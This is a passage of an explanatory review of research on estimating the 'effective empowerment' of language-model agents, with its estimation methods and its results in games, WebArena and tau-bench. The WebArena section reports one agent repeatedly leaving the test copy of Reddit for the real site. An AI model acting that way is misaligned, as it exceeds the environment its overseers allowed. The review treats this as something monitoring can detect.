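With five equally likely goals, the maximum goal revelation is 2.32 bits, so the outcomes left 1.825 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Nearly all of this, 1.687 bits, came from the randomness of the outcomes. The other 0.138 bits arose because the same action was best for two different goals in a third of the states.

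Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then checked whether the measures ranked the 50 states of each environment in the same order. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of states that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Measures compared | Rank agreement | Pairs in the same order | Same best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity and goal revelation | 0.75 | 88% | 57.8% |
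| Goal revelation and floor | 0.62 | 81% | 41.8% |
| Capacity and floor | 0.58 | 79% | Not reported |

In this simulation, the floor always rises with the agent's average success rate, so capacity has the same agreement with success as with the floor, 0.58. If we pick two states from the same environment and predict that the agent will succeed more often in the one with more empowerment, we will be right about 79% of the time.

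The paper compares the agreement on the best state to a coin flip, but this understates it, because two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time. The misses were also close, since the state with the highest goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for capacity.

However, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, the design favours agreement. Every outcome is a goal, so there are no irrelevant outcomes, like the seven switches, for the agent to influence. Each goal is also matched to its own outcome, and the agent never confuses two goals. Adding irrelevant outcomes or swapping goals could reduce the agreement to zero.

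Agreement also fell as the environments grew from four actions and three outcomes to twelve actions and eight outcomes. It fell from 0.86 to 0.70 between capacity and goal revelation, and from 0.69 to 0.56 between goal revelation and the floor. Websites have far more actions and outcomes than these environments, but they are also much less random, and agreement was higher when each action had a more predictable outcome. We therefore can't extrapolate from the simulation to the web.

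The simulation also varies only the environment. The agent always chooses the best action for its goal, so the results show how well empowerment ranks situations for a perfectly rational agent. To use effective empowerment as an indicator of capability, we need to know how well it ranks agents of different skill in the same situation, which the simulation doesn't test.

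## Estimating effective empowerment from text, and checking it in games

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues could calculate every quantity in their simulation because they had generated the outcome probabilities themselves. Nobody has such probabilities for a language-model agent, but researchers do have records of its attempts, including the observations it read and the actions it wrote.

With enough records, counting gives the probabilities. If an agent moved left from a certain square 50 times, and 20 of those records have it in the corner three steps later, the estimated probability of that outcome is 20/50. In general,

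estimated P(s\* | s, a) = N(s, a, s\*) / N(s, a)

where N(s, a, s\*) is the number of records in which action a in state s preceded the later state s\*, and N(s, a) is the number in which the agent took action a in state s. Putting these estimates into the formula for effective empowerment gives a score for each state. Song and colleagues call this *direct estimation*.

### Why counting fails on text

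Counting treats two observations as the same state only if they match exactly. One record can describe a grid position as "agent at (2, 3)" and another as "the agent stands in column 2, row 3", and they would be counted as two states. Web pages contain dates, message counts and rotating adverts, so an agent may never read the same string twice.

If a string occurs only once, the records contain only one action for it, with an estimated probability of 1, so the state scores 0 bits however much influence the agent really had. If the string occurs twice, the estimate can instead be too high. Suppose the agent moved left once and right once, bumped into a wall both times, and then read two differently worded descriptions of the same square. These count as two actions with two distinct outcomes, so the state scores 1 bit.

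Most states can be rare even when the wording is fixed. A 4-by-4 grid with an agent and six interchangeable boxes has 80,080 possible arrangements, so thousands of attempts still leave most of them unvisited or visited only once or twice.

### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, had already replaced counting with a neural network. They wanted to compute the original empowerment, the capacity from a sequence of actions to the final state, for agents that see images. Their network, called a decoder, receives the starting state s and the final state s′ and gives a probability q for each sequence of actions that could have led from one to the other. The estimate is

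H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(a | s, s′)

The first term is the uncertainty about the actions before the outcome is known, and the second subtracts the decoder's remaining uncertainty afterwards. The sum equals the mutual information if the decoder's probabilities are correct and is too low if they are wrong. For example, a switch that always controls its lamp and is up half the time carries 1 bit. A decoder that uses the lamp's state to assign the correct switch position a probability of only 0.9 gives an estimate of 1 + log₂ 0.9, or 0.85 bits. With a probability of 0.01, the estimate would be −5.6 bits.

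This is a *variational* estimate, which means that training searches for the network that brings a lower bound as close as possible to the true value. A second network adjusts the action probabilities to find the maximum. Mohamed and Rezende compared the result with exact values from the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm in grids with at most 400 positions, which their networks saw only as images of 20 by 20 pixels. In a layout with two rooms, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an R² of 0.90. So the estimates rose and fell with the exact values almost perfectly, but didn't always equal them. (In the same year, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, sped up the calculation for continuous worlds by assuming that outcomes follow bell curves.)

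In most of these experiments, the agent chose among five actions, but a decoder for a web agent would need to assign a probability to every text the agent might have typed. Song and colleagues avoid this by training networks only to compare outcomes. They also omit the search for a maximum, because effective empowerment depends on the agent's own policy.

### How EELMA works

Their algorithm is called EELMA, for *Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. It has six steps:

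1. Let the agent make many attempts with different goals, and save every observation and action.
2. Draw triples from these records. Each contains an observation o, the action a that the agent took next, and an observation o\* from a random number of steps later.
3. Convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For the games, Song and colleagues use a small model with 33 million parameters, E5-Small-v2, and a further network that shortens its output to 32 numbers.
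4. Train a score that measures how well o\* fits o and a together.
5. Train another score that measures how well o\* fits o alone.
6. For each triple, subtract the score without the action from the score with it. The average difference is the estimate of effective empowerment.

The embeddings address the problem that the same position can be described in different words. If two descriptions of a position have nearly the same embedding, they count as nearly the same state in the scores, and the networks learn about that position from both.

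The scores come from a multiple-choice test called *InfoNCE*, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. EELMA takes triples in batches of 256. For each triple, the network must pick which of the batch's 256 later observations actually followed. The other 255 are called *negative samples*. The network turns o and a into one list of 32 numbers and each candidate into another, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get the candidate's score f. The probability it gives a candidate is e^f divided by the sum of e^f over all 256. Training adjusts the network to give the true candidate a higher probability.

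A network can do well at this test by giving a high score to candidates that are much more common after this observation and action than they are overall. For a perfectly trained network,

score with action = log [ P(o\* | o, a) / P(o\*) ] + c₁

score without action = log [ P(o\* | o) / P(o\*) ] + c₂

P(o\*) is the overall share of o\* among the later observations in the records, and c₁ and c₂ are offsets. Both formulas contain P(o\*), so it cancels when we subtract:

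difference = log [ P(o\* | o, a) / P(o\* | o) ] + c₁ − c₂

Apart from the offsets, this is the quantity that effective empowerment averages.

Suppose a robot is in a hall, and 5% of all later observations in its records are of the kitchen. The share rises to 25% for observations that follow the hall, and to 50% for those that follow the hall and the action "go left". Using base-2 logarithms and no offsets, the score is log₂(0.5/0.05), or 3.32 bits, with the action and log₂(0.25/0.05), or 2.32 bits, without it. The difference is 1 bit because going left doubled the chance of the kitchen. If the kitchen made up 10% of the records instead of 5%, both scores would be 1 bit lower and the difference would be the same.

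In the games, EELMA's estimates levelled off after about 10,000 training steps, and training typically took about four hours on one Nvidia A100 processor.

### What bias remains

InfoNCE leaves the offsets undetermined for any number of negative samples, as Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) show in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. If we add 5 to the scores of all 256 candidates, for example, every probability stays the same, so the network does equally well at the test. Since each observation and action has its own test, each can have its own offset, so c₁ can depend on o and a, and c₂ on o. Song and colleagues instead treat the offsets as constants whose effect disappears as the number of negative samples grows.

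In the kitchen example, an offset of 0.4 bits in the score with the action would raise the estimate from 1 bit to 1.4, and training wouldn't correct it. Because the two scores can have different offsets, subtracting one from the other may not remove the error. The offsets could also differ between two agents if researchers train separate scores on each agent's records.

Ryu and colleagues solve this by adding the answer "none of these" to the test, with a fixed score, and including tests where that is correct. Adding 5 to every candidate's score would now make "none of these" seem less likely, so the offset has to be right. In experiments where the true mutual information ranged from 2 to 10 bits, this version gave the closest estimates overall of the methods they compared. Another solution would be to measure the offset after training. The average of P(o\* | o, a) / P(o\*) over all later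 observations is exactly 1, so if the average of e^f for some observation and action is 1.5, the score is too high by log 1.5.

The offsets may be small in practice. When Ryu and colleagues trained an image-recognition network with each version, the extra answer did not improve accuracy (65.7% with it, 66.0% without). They suggest that the offsets were either nearly constant or irrelevant to that task. In EELMA, constant offsets would not matter if they were the same in both scores.

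We could avoid the offsets by using the network's performance on the test instead of its scores. The average of log₂ [ e^f for the true candidate / average e^f over all candidates ] is a lower bound on the mutual information, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the average. But with K candidates, this bound can't exceed log₂ K (8 bits for 256 candidates), and Ryu and colleagues show that it stays below the true value for any finite K. If the true value is 2 bits, the bound is at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 bits with 64.

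This ceiling matters when the observation alone gives a lot of information about the future. Suppose o gives 10 bits of information about o\*, and the action adds 0.3. The formula of Ryu and colleagues limits the two bounds to 7.68 and 7.73 bits for 256 candidates. If both reached these limits, their difference would be 0.06 bits instead of 0.3. EELMA avoids this ceiling by using the scores themselves, but this leaves the offsets undetermined.

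The choice of negative samples can also make it hard for the network to learn the action's effect. In one set of Gridworld experiments, the records come from 1,600 attempts, each with its own random arrangement of boxes. If we draw 256 triples at random from attempts of equal length, there is only about a 15% chance that at least one of the 255 negative samples comes from the same attempt as the true candidate. So the network can usually pick the right answer by comparing the boxes, without considering the action. A perfect score would still include the action's effect, but training provides few examples to learn it from. Taking more negative samples from the same attempt would help.

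*Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) describes a different way to isolate what one variable adds to another. In EELMA, this would mean first training the score without the action, then fixing it and training only a correction for the action. The correction estimates the desired ratio directly, for any number of candidates. It still has an undetermined offset, because adding the same number to every candidate's correction doesn't change the test result.

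### Why estimates can be negative

True mutual information is never negative, but EELMA's estimates sometimes are. For example, if an agent tries to push a box that is out of reach, and none of its other moves would have an effect either, the two scores should be equal and their difference zero. But each score has its own training errors and offset, so the difference could be 0.05 or −0.05 bits. Song and colleagues attribute their negative estimates to small samples and approximation error. In some of their web experiments, the average for a group of actions was about −0.1 bits.

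Negative values can also appear even when the scores are correct. A trial in which the noisy switch fails contributes −2.32 bits, and only the average over many trials is sure to be positive. When an action has only a few records, they can easily include too many of its unlikely outcomes, which can make its average negative.

Replacing negative estimates with zero would bias the average upward, because it would remove errors that make estimates too low and keep those that make them too high. Estimates slightly above or below zero are best read as about zero, within the error.

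Song and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, but it is the difference between two lower bounds, which can exceed the true difference. If the value with the action is 0.1 bits too low and the value without it is 0.3 bits too low, the difference is 0.2 bits too high. In Gridworld, EELMA's average was higher than the average from counting.

### Comparing the estimates with counting

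Song and colleagues tested EELMA in two games where empowerment can also be estimated directly by counting. The games were a 5-by-5 Gridworld with four boxes and the Tower of Hanoi with four disks. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played both and was instructed to reason before each move. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the direct estimates ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

To imitate natural language, they then had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite each observation as a sentence, with instructions to vary the wording as much as possible. The model sometimes garbled the content. One sentence described boxes at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4) as in corners, although (2, 2) is the centre of the grid. Another replaced disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 with "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

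The table gives each method's error and mean, both in bits. The error is the *root-mean-square error*, the square root of the average squared difference between the method's estimates and those made directly from the original observations. The mean is the average of the method's estimates.

| Method and observations | Gridworld: error | Gridworld: mean | Hanoi: error | Hanoi: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
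| Counting, fixed format | – | 0.134 | – | 0.295 |
| EELMA, fixed format | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.158 | 0.223 |
| Counting, paraphrased | 0.302 | 0.011 | 0.438 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, paraphrased | 0.048 | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.025 |

In Gridworld, paraphrasing reduced the mean count-based estimate from 0.134 bits to 0.011, as we would expect if most sentences occurred only once and so scored zero. EELMA's mean hardly changed, and its error was about a sixth of the count-based error.

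The results for the Tower of Hanoi contradict each other. A root-mean-square error of 0.127 bits would be good, but the mean estimate for paraphrased observations is 0.270 bits below the true mean. The error can't be smaller than the difference between the two means if both are calculated over the same states with the same weights. The numbers may come from different runs or use different weights, but Song and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They describe EELMA as robust to paraphrasing in both games in the main text, but write in the appendix that its estimates degrade substantially in the Tower of Hanoi. So the evidence for robustness is good in Gridworld but unclear in the Tower of Hanoi.

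The values from counting are also estimates, because they come from recorded attempts instead of the rules of the game. Counting tends to give a positive value even when the agent's actions have no influence. Suppose an agent visits a state 100 times, chooses equally often between two actions that don't affect where it goes, and ends up in one of 10 equally likely places. By chance, the mix of places will differ slightly between the two actions, so counting will give the state about 0.07 bits on average, which is half of the mean in Gridworld. The comparison is therefore most reliable for states that the agent visited often.

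EELMA's accuracy also depended on the embedding model. In Gridworld with paraphrased observations, the error was 0.054 bits with E5-Small-v2 and 0.045 with a version more than three times as large. MiniLM-L6-v2, the smallest of the three models tested, had the lowest error, 0.034 bits. These results required some further training of the embedding model. The best method was *LoRA*, which adds a small number of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Using E5-Small-v2 without further training roughly doubled the error, to 0.107 bits, while retraining its last two layers, or all of it, made the training collapse. Researchers can check such choices in a game against values from counting, but they have no reliable values to check against on the web.

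Song and colleagues also asked a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge the empowerment of each state from a summary of the records. Its answers were 10 to 25 times too high. But they had asked for a score from 0 to 10, not a number of bits, and their prompt defined empowerment as the maximum over policies. The size of the error is therefore weak evidence about how well a language model could judge effective empowerment. A rank correlation would have been a fairer test.

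### Does the score follow reward?

The main experiment in the games compared agents that differed in their language model, how much of their earlier output they could see, and whether the prompt told them to reason before acting. Song and colleagues collected 1,600 attempts per agent in a 4-by-4 Gridworld with six movable boxes, and 800 in the Tower of Hanoi with four disks. They estimated each agent's effective empowerment from these records and compared it with the agent's average discounted reward.

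Every attempt had a random starting position and a random goal. This is close to what the theorem of Myers and colleagues assumes, and it keeps a competent agent from scoring zero on empowerment. The games are therefore a favourable test of the hypothesis that empowerment follows average reward.

The models tested include OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the open models Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, all released between 2023 and early 2025. Most were recent when the project's original plan, MATS's *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, was written in the winter of 2024–25. (MATS is a training programme for AI safety researchers.) Current models are several generations ahead, and the experiment doesn't show whether the score can still distinguish between agents that solve such games easily.

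Song and colleagues found a strong correlation between effective empowerment and average discounted reward in both games. The agents they tested varied widely, from small models to GPT-4o, with and without reasoning. A correlation across such a mixed group can be strong even if effective empowerment is no use for distinguishing between two good agents.

Removing the instruction to reason step by step had the largest effect, lowering estimated empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. (Song and colleagues report these reductions as 99% and 65%, but the rounded numbers imply about 95% and 69%.) At 0.01 bits, knowing the agent's action barely helps predict where things will be later. The agent may have made the same move nearly every time it was in a given position, or it may have kept trying moves that had no effect. It probably wasn't moving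 at random, since random moves change the agent's position and would probably score higher. Measuring the entropy of the agent's actions in each position would help show which explanation is right.

Agents that could see their responses from the previous one, two or three steps had higher empowerment scores and earned more reward than agents without this memory. In the Tower of Hanoi, the score rose from about 0.3 bits with no memory to about 0.4 with three steps. Memory can make the effects of an agent's moves last longer by helping it avoid undoing its last move. But the score may also rise because a remembered plan affects both the agent's present move and its later ones, as the goal did in the two-step walk.

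Song and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 in five sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the score rose with size. It didn't clearly do so in Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2, but they tested only three sizes of Gemma and two of Llama, too few to establish a trend or rule one out. The hypothesis is that the score follows reward, and a larger model may be no better at these games, so a score that doesn't rise with size isn't necessarily a failure of the measure. The commercial models generally scored higher than the open ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored higher and performed better than cheaper models such as GPT-4o mini.

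All these scores are small compared with what the games allow. The Tower of Hanoi has at most three legal moves at any time, and an agent that chose evenly among three moves with distinct, lasting effects would score 1.58 bits. The differences between agents are also not much larger than EELMA's errors. In the comparison with counting, EELMA's mean for the Tower of Hanoi was 0.07 bits too low, while three steps of memory raised the score by about 0.1 bits. If the error is similar for every agent, it doesn't affect their ranking, but Song and colleagues compared EELMA with counting only for GPT-4o mini.

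**Harder games.** When Song and colleagues added boxes or disks, the agents' reward fell, and so did their empowerment relative to capacity. The researchers conclude that the agents struggle with larger versions of a game even though the rules are the same. They expect that people who understand the rules would keep their influence as the game grows, but they didn't test this on people.

Discounted reward would fall with more disks even for a perfect player, because the solutions get longer. Moving between the two arrangements that are farthest apart takes a perfect player 7 moves with three disks and 31 with five. If γ is 0.9, the discounted reward for that task falls from 0.48 to 0.04. Comparing the agents with a perfect player at each size would separate the effect of longer solutions from that of worse play.

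## Web browsing and tool use: where the score follows reward and where it does not

Websites lack most of the features that made the two games a favourable test, such as a known set of states with goals spread almost evenly over them. To test whether effective empowerment still follows reward there, Song and colleagues used four sites from WebArena, a benchmark made of working copies of websites. The sites were an online shop (Shopping), a control panel for running a shop (Shopping Admin), and copies of the forum Reddit and of GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code.

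The example tasks on WebArena's page include setting up an empty GitLab repository with a given name and telling a customer when their latest order will arrive. Programs grade the attempts. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), these programs may check the state of the site (for example, whether an item is in the cart), compare the final web address with the expected one, or run a script for more complex conditions.

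At each step, the agent reads a text outline of the page, up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), along with the page's address, the user's objective and the agent's last action. It reasons in writing, then chooses one action, such as clicking, typing, scrolling or going to an address. It ends the attempt with a "stop" action, which can contain an answer for the user.

The table shows the results for three OpenAI models. The number of steps is an average over successful attempts, and the empowerment score is an average over three training runs of EELMA.

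| Site | Model | Successes | Success rate | Steps | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | GPT-4o mini | 20 of 180 | 11.1% | 19.3 | 0.032 | 0.417 bits |
| | GPT-4o | 26 of 180 | 14.4% | 18.3 | 0.063 | 0.508 |
| | o3 | 22 of 181 | 12.2% | 15.4 | 0.035 | 0.383 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o mini | 5 of 106 | 4.7% | 21.2 | 0.015 | 0.421 |
| | GPT-4o | 15 of 106 | 14.2% | 13.6 | 0.054 | 0.710 |
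| | o3 | 18 of 105 | 17.1% | 19.7 | 0.032 | 0.387 |
| Shopping Admin | GPT-4o mini | 17 of 182 | 9.3% | 17.2 | 0.046 | 0.356 |
| | GPT-4o | 27 of 182 | 14.8% | 15.2 | 0.069 | 0.455 |
| | o3 | 31 of 182 | 17.0% | 20.9 | 0.060 | 0.362 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o mini | 29 of 187 | 15.5% | 17.8 | 0.070 | 0.496 |
| | GPT-4o | 24 of 187 | 12.8% | 18.4 | 0.066 | 0.688 |
| | o3 | 28 of 187 | 15.0% | 21.7 | 0.059 | 0.553 |

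Both columns describe the same agents, but the rewards come only from WebArena's own tasks, while the empowerment scores also use attempts at the extra goals that a language model wrote. This difference makes the test somewhat harder and more realistic, because anyone using empowerment as a general indicator would want it to predict reward on tasks outside the records.

It isn't clear which embedding model produced the scores. The 2025 version of the paper names a Jina AI model and the 2026 version names E5-Mistral, yet o3's scores on the two shopping sites are identical in both. In Gridworld, the choice and training of the embedding model changed the error by up to a factor of three.

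### What the correlations consist of

Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and discounted reward on GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin, and a flat relationship on Shopping. They use the symbol for a rank correlation, but these numbers can't be rank correlations between models. Without ties, a rank correlation between four models must be a multiple of 0.2, and one between three models must be ±0.5 or ±1. Counting each training run of EELMA as a separate point doesn't produce the reported numbers either. For the three OpenAI models on GitLab, it gives 0.48.

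The ordinary linear correlation, which measures how close the points are to a straight line, matches the reported values. Calculated from the three rows for each site, it is 0.94 on GitLab, 0.86 on Reddit, 0.83 on Shopping Admin and −0.11 on Shopping. Each reported correlation therefore probably comes from three points and leaves out the fourth model that Song and colleagues tested, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B.

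Three points can easily fall close to a line by chance. If two quantities were unrelated and normally distributed, three points would still give a correlation of at least 0.94 about 11% of the time and at least 0.83 about 19% of the time. High correlations on three sites are more convincing than a high correlation on one, but less convincing than three independent results, because the same three models appear each time.

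The high values mostly reflect GPT-4o, which had the highest discounted reward on these three sites and the highest empowerment on all four. On GitLab and Reddit, o3 earned more reward than GPT-4o mini but had lower empowerment, so the rank correlation on both sites is 0.5. It is 1 on Shopping Admin and −0.5 on Shopping.

GPT-4o's lead in empowerment is unlikely to be due to chance in training, since it scored highest on every site in all three runs. The order of the other models is less certain. On Shopping Admin, o3's average is slightly above GPT-4o mini's, but o3 scored lower in two of the three runs. In 11 of the 12 rows, the first run gave the highest score or tied for it. The models therefore seem to share some of the error in each run, so comparisons within a run are more reliable than the spread between runs suggests. All three runs used the same records, so they don't show how much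 the scores would change if the agents attempted the tasks again.

### Success rate gives a different answer

The theorem of Myers and colleagues concerns discounted reward, but people who use agents often care more about whether the task gets done. The results look much weaker when measured by success rate. This comparison is our own reading of the published results, and Song and colleagues don't make it.

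| Site | Correlation of empowerment with discounted reward | Correlation of empowerment with success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Reddit | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shopping Admin | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Shopping | −0.11 | −0.99 |

On Reddit, o3 has the highest success rate of the three models, 17.1%, and the lowest empowerment, 0.387 bits. GPT-4o leads on both discounted reward and empowerment. Someone choosing an agent for Reddit by empowerment would pick GPT-4o, which would be right if speed mattered enough but possibly wrong otherwise.

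These correlations have the same weakness as the reported ones, since each comes from only three points. The −0.99 on Shopping is based on 29, 24 and 28 successes, and differences that small could easily arise by chance. On Reddit, o3 had 18 successes and GPT-4o had 15, so we can't conclude that o3 is the more successful agent there. But if the two are about equally successful, it is still odd that one scores nearly twice as high as the other on a measure of capability.

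Empowerment probably agrees better with discounted reward partly because both fall when an agent wastes steps. Suppose one agent completes a task with ten clicks, each giving 0.8 bits of information about later pages. A second agent makes the same ten clicks and also clicks ten times on things that do nothing. The second agent averages about 0.4 bits per step because half of its steps contribute nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra clicks also reduce its discounted reward by about two-thirds, but they don't lower its success rate.

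On Reddit, o3's successful attempts took 19.7 steps on average, compared with 13.6 for GPT-4o, which fits this explanation. On GitLab, o3 took fewer steps than GPT-4o but lost more reward to discounting. Dividing discounted reward by success rate shows that o3 kept about 29% of its reward and GPT-4o about 43%. This can happen if some of GPT-4o's successes were very short. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, successes in 2 and 34 steps keep 42% of their reward on average, whereas two successes in 15 steps each keep only 21%. A few quick successes can therefore determine which agent has the highest discounted reward, particularly when an agent has only about 20 successes.

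### Shopping: finding the page and getting the answer wrong

Song and colleagues suggest that the relationship is flat on Shopping because reasoning about prices may limit the agents there. One of their examples is a task that asks for the price range of a Canon photo printer. An agent that navigates the shop well could find the right products and still fail to work out the lowest and highest price. Song and colleagues add that empowerment on Shopping was already fairly high, so a lack of influence probably didn't limit the agents.

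This is a conjecture, but the way agents give answers makes it plausible. An answer is part of the stop action, after which the agent sees no further pages. Suppose two agents open the same product pages, then one answers "20 to 90 dollars" and the other "20 to 900 dollars". Their records are identical until the last action, and that action has no later observation for EELMA to predict, so their empowerment scores are the same even though only one earns the reward. The problem is smaller when the task is to change something. If an agent gives a new repository the wrong name, that name can appear on the pages it sees next.

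However, the other sites have questions too, so this doesn't explain why Shopping is different. The agents also did no worse on Shopping, where their success rate over the three models was 14.4%, compared with 13.7% on Shopping Admin, 12.6% on GitLab and 12.0% on Reddit. If price reasoning held the agents back on Shopping, other problems held them back at least as much on the other three sites.

A simpler explanation is that the three agents were about equally good at the Shopping tasks. If agents hardly differ in performance, no measure can reliably correlate with it. That would explain the missing correlation, but not why GPT-4o's empowerment was 0.688 bits and GPT-4o mini's was 0.496, a difference that did not predict how well they did.

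Researchers could settle which explanation is right by checking the records of each failed attempt to see whether the agent had opened the page that contains the answer. If GPT-4o opened the right page more often than GPT-4o mini but then gave more wrong answers, its higher empowerment would reflect a real advantage in navigating the site, and the conjecture would be correct. If it opened the right page no more often, its higher score would have to come from influence that didn't help with the tasks.

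### Reddit: leaving the test site

Qwen2.5-32B's attempts at tasks on a copy of Reddit show that an agent's influence can be of no use for its task. In 43 of its 106 attempts (40.6%), the model left the copy and went to an address outside the test environment, more than twice as often as any other model. It made 229 such visits, including 130 to the real Reddit, 41 to Reddit's help site and 49 that ended on a blank page. Song and colleagues call this jailbreaking, but they also describe it as confusion between the copy and the real site, which seems the better description because the agent's task was about Reddit.

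Visiting outside pages could not earn a reward, because WebArena's programs check the copy of the site, but it still raised Qwen's empowerment score. Outside pages look different from every page in the copy, and an agent that leaves is likely to stay outside for at least a few steps, so the decision to leave gives information about what the agent will see later. If an agent leaves from a certain page 40% of the time and stays away, that decision gives 0.97 bits of information. An agent that always stays on the site doesn't get these bits, even though the task requires staying.

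The higher score was misleading as a prediction of reward, but it is useful to someone monitoring agents because it shows that an agent has moved somewhere nobody expected. A benchmark score would show this only as another failed task.

Researchers could easily remove the effect here by treating all outside addresses as a single state, or by ending an attempt when the agent leaves. But they would first have to notice the problem, which required reading the records with the tasks in mind. If the tasks had included looking something up on the real Reddit, Song and colleagues would have had no reason to discount visits to it.

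### Customer service: different errors count as different outcomes

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service conversations. A language model plays the customer, and the agent being tested replies and calls software tools that read or change a database, while following the company's rules. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. When the benchmark appeared, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. It was also inconsistent, with a less than 25% chance of completing a retail task in all eight attempts.

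Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the benchmark's two domains, airline and retail. In the airline domain, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 and 0.74 bits, and followed performance as they had predicted. This is weak support, since three models fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. The difference between the two larger models, 0.03 bits, is also no larger than the variation between training runs in some of the WebArena results.

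In the retail domain, the models completed only 3 to 7% of the tasks, and empowerment did not follow performance. Song and colleagues explain that the smaller models made a greater variety of invalid tool calls, which gave them high empowerment scores even though the calls achieved nothing.

Invalid tool calls can score highly, unlike invalid moves in the games. In Gridworld, a move into a wall changes nothing, so all invalid moves lead to the same observation and score about zero. Software tools usually reply to an invalid call with an error message, which can depend on the call. Suppose an agent makes one of four invalid calls with equal probability, and each returns a different error: the order doesn't exist, the item is out of stock, the payment method is unknown, or a field is missing. The call then gives 2 bits of information about the next observation and 0 bits about the database.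 EELMA works with observations, so it would count the 2 bits. An agent that made the one correct call every time would score 0. This is our explanation for the high scores, and an analysis of the retail records could test it.

The influence of an error message should fade as the look-ahead gets longer if the agent moves on to something else, but a weak agent often doesn't. If it keeps responding to the same error in the same way, the rest of the conversation depends on its first mistake, and the formula gives that mistake as much lasting influence as a correct decision.

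Measuring influence on the database instead of the conversation would remove this problem, and *τ-bench* already compares database states. But an agent has to find an order before it can change it, and looking up an order doesn't change the database, so the agent would get no direct credit for collecting the right information.

Song and colleagues' results for web browsing and customer service are more mixed than their summary for general readers, which states that empowerment "reliably predicts" performance in both. Excluding Qwen2.5-32B, empowerment followed discounted reward on three of four websites. In customer service, it followed performance in one of two domains. When they pooled all four models and all four websites, the rank correlation was only 0.39.

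### When the score should follow reward

The failures and the theory together suggest four conditions under which we can expect effective empowerment to follow reward. The evidence for them differs.

The agents need varied goals, spread over the states that the estimate covers, because by definition a competent agent with a single goal scores close to zero. Nobody has tested how much the choice of goals matters on the web, which would require running one agent with several sets of goals and comparing its scores. The number of tasks is a poor guide to their variety. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro* that WebArena's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates. Many tasks differ only in details such as a name or a date, and may lead the agent through nearly the same pages. If every task led to its own recognisable behaviour, a deterministic agent could generate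 up to 9.7 bits per attempt, but with one behaviour per template the limit would be 7.9 bits. The goals that Song and colleagues added may have increased the variety, and comparing estimates with and without them would show by how much.

For empowerment to follow reward, the agents must also be limited by their ability to reach the right state. If they can all reach the right page and differ only in what they conclude from it, their rewards will differ for reasons that empowerment doesn't measure. Song and colleagues suggest that this may explain the Shopping results, but they didn't test it. The games met the condition by design, because reaching the target square or arrangement of disks was the whole task.

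Performance must be far enough above zero for differences in reward to show up. Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks each, and one completes 3 and the other 7. That difference could easily arise by chance, so even a perfect measure of capability might rank the agents in the opposite order from reward. Their empowerment can still differ a lot, because agents can fail in many ways and have more influence in some than in others. The evidence for this condition comes from one domain, retail, and doesn't show how high performance must be. Success rates on WebArena were between 4.7 and 17.1%, not far above retail's 3 to 7%, so some of the disagreement there may have the same cause.

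Finally, the states that agents influence must matter to the tasks. This condition has the most support. The switchboard example of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proves that influence over irrelevant states can exceed useful influence by any amount, and Qwen's visits to the real Reddit are an example from an actual test. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) train agents to seek states with high empowerment. They warn of the same problem, that such an agent can get a high score by disturbing things that it can control but that have no meaning, so they measure influence only over variables they choose. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, they count what the agent is carrying but not its health, hunger or thirst. Control over its health would include the ability to lower it, which nobody wants the agent to practise. In simulated football, one of their versions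 counts only the ball's position.

Somebody has to choose these variables, but that is less work than writing tasks. Choosing to count the contents of an inventory covers many possible goals, and nobody has to grade any attempts.

The games met three of these conditions by design: the goals were random, success meant reaching a state, and every reachable state could be a goal. This may be why the correlation was strong there even though the agents differed in many ways. On a new website, a researcher has to grade some attempts to check success rates, and has to know something about the tasks to judge whether the states matter. So it is hard to know whether to trust the score without some of the information it is meant to replace.

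Even if all four conditions hold, the agent must also use its influence to pursue the goal it was given, which the off-by-one agent at the four doors never does.

### What newer agents would add

These tests used only models from 2024 and 2025, and researchers don't seem to have repeated them with newer models. Ji and colleagues cite the work, but they experimented with agents trained from scratch in simulated worlds, not language models.

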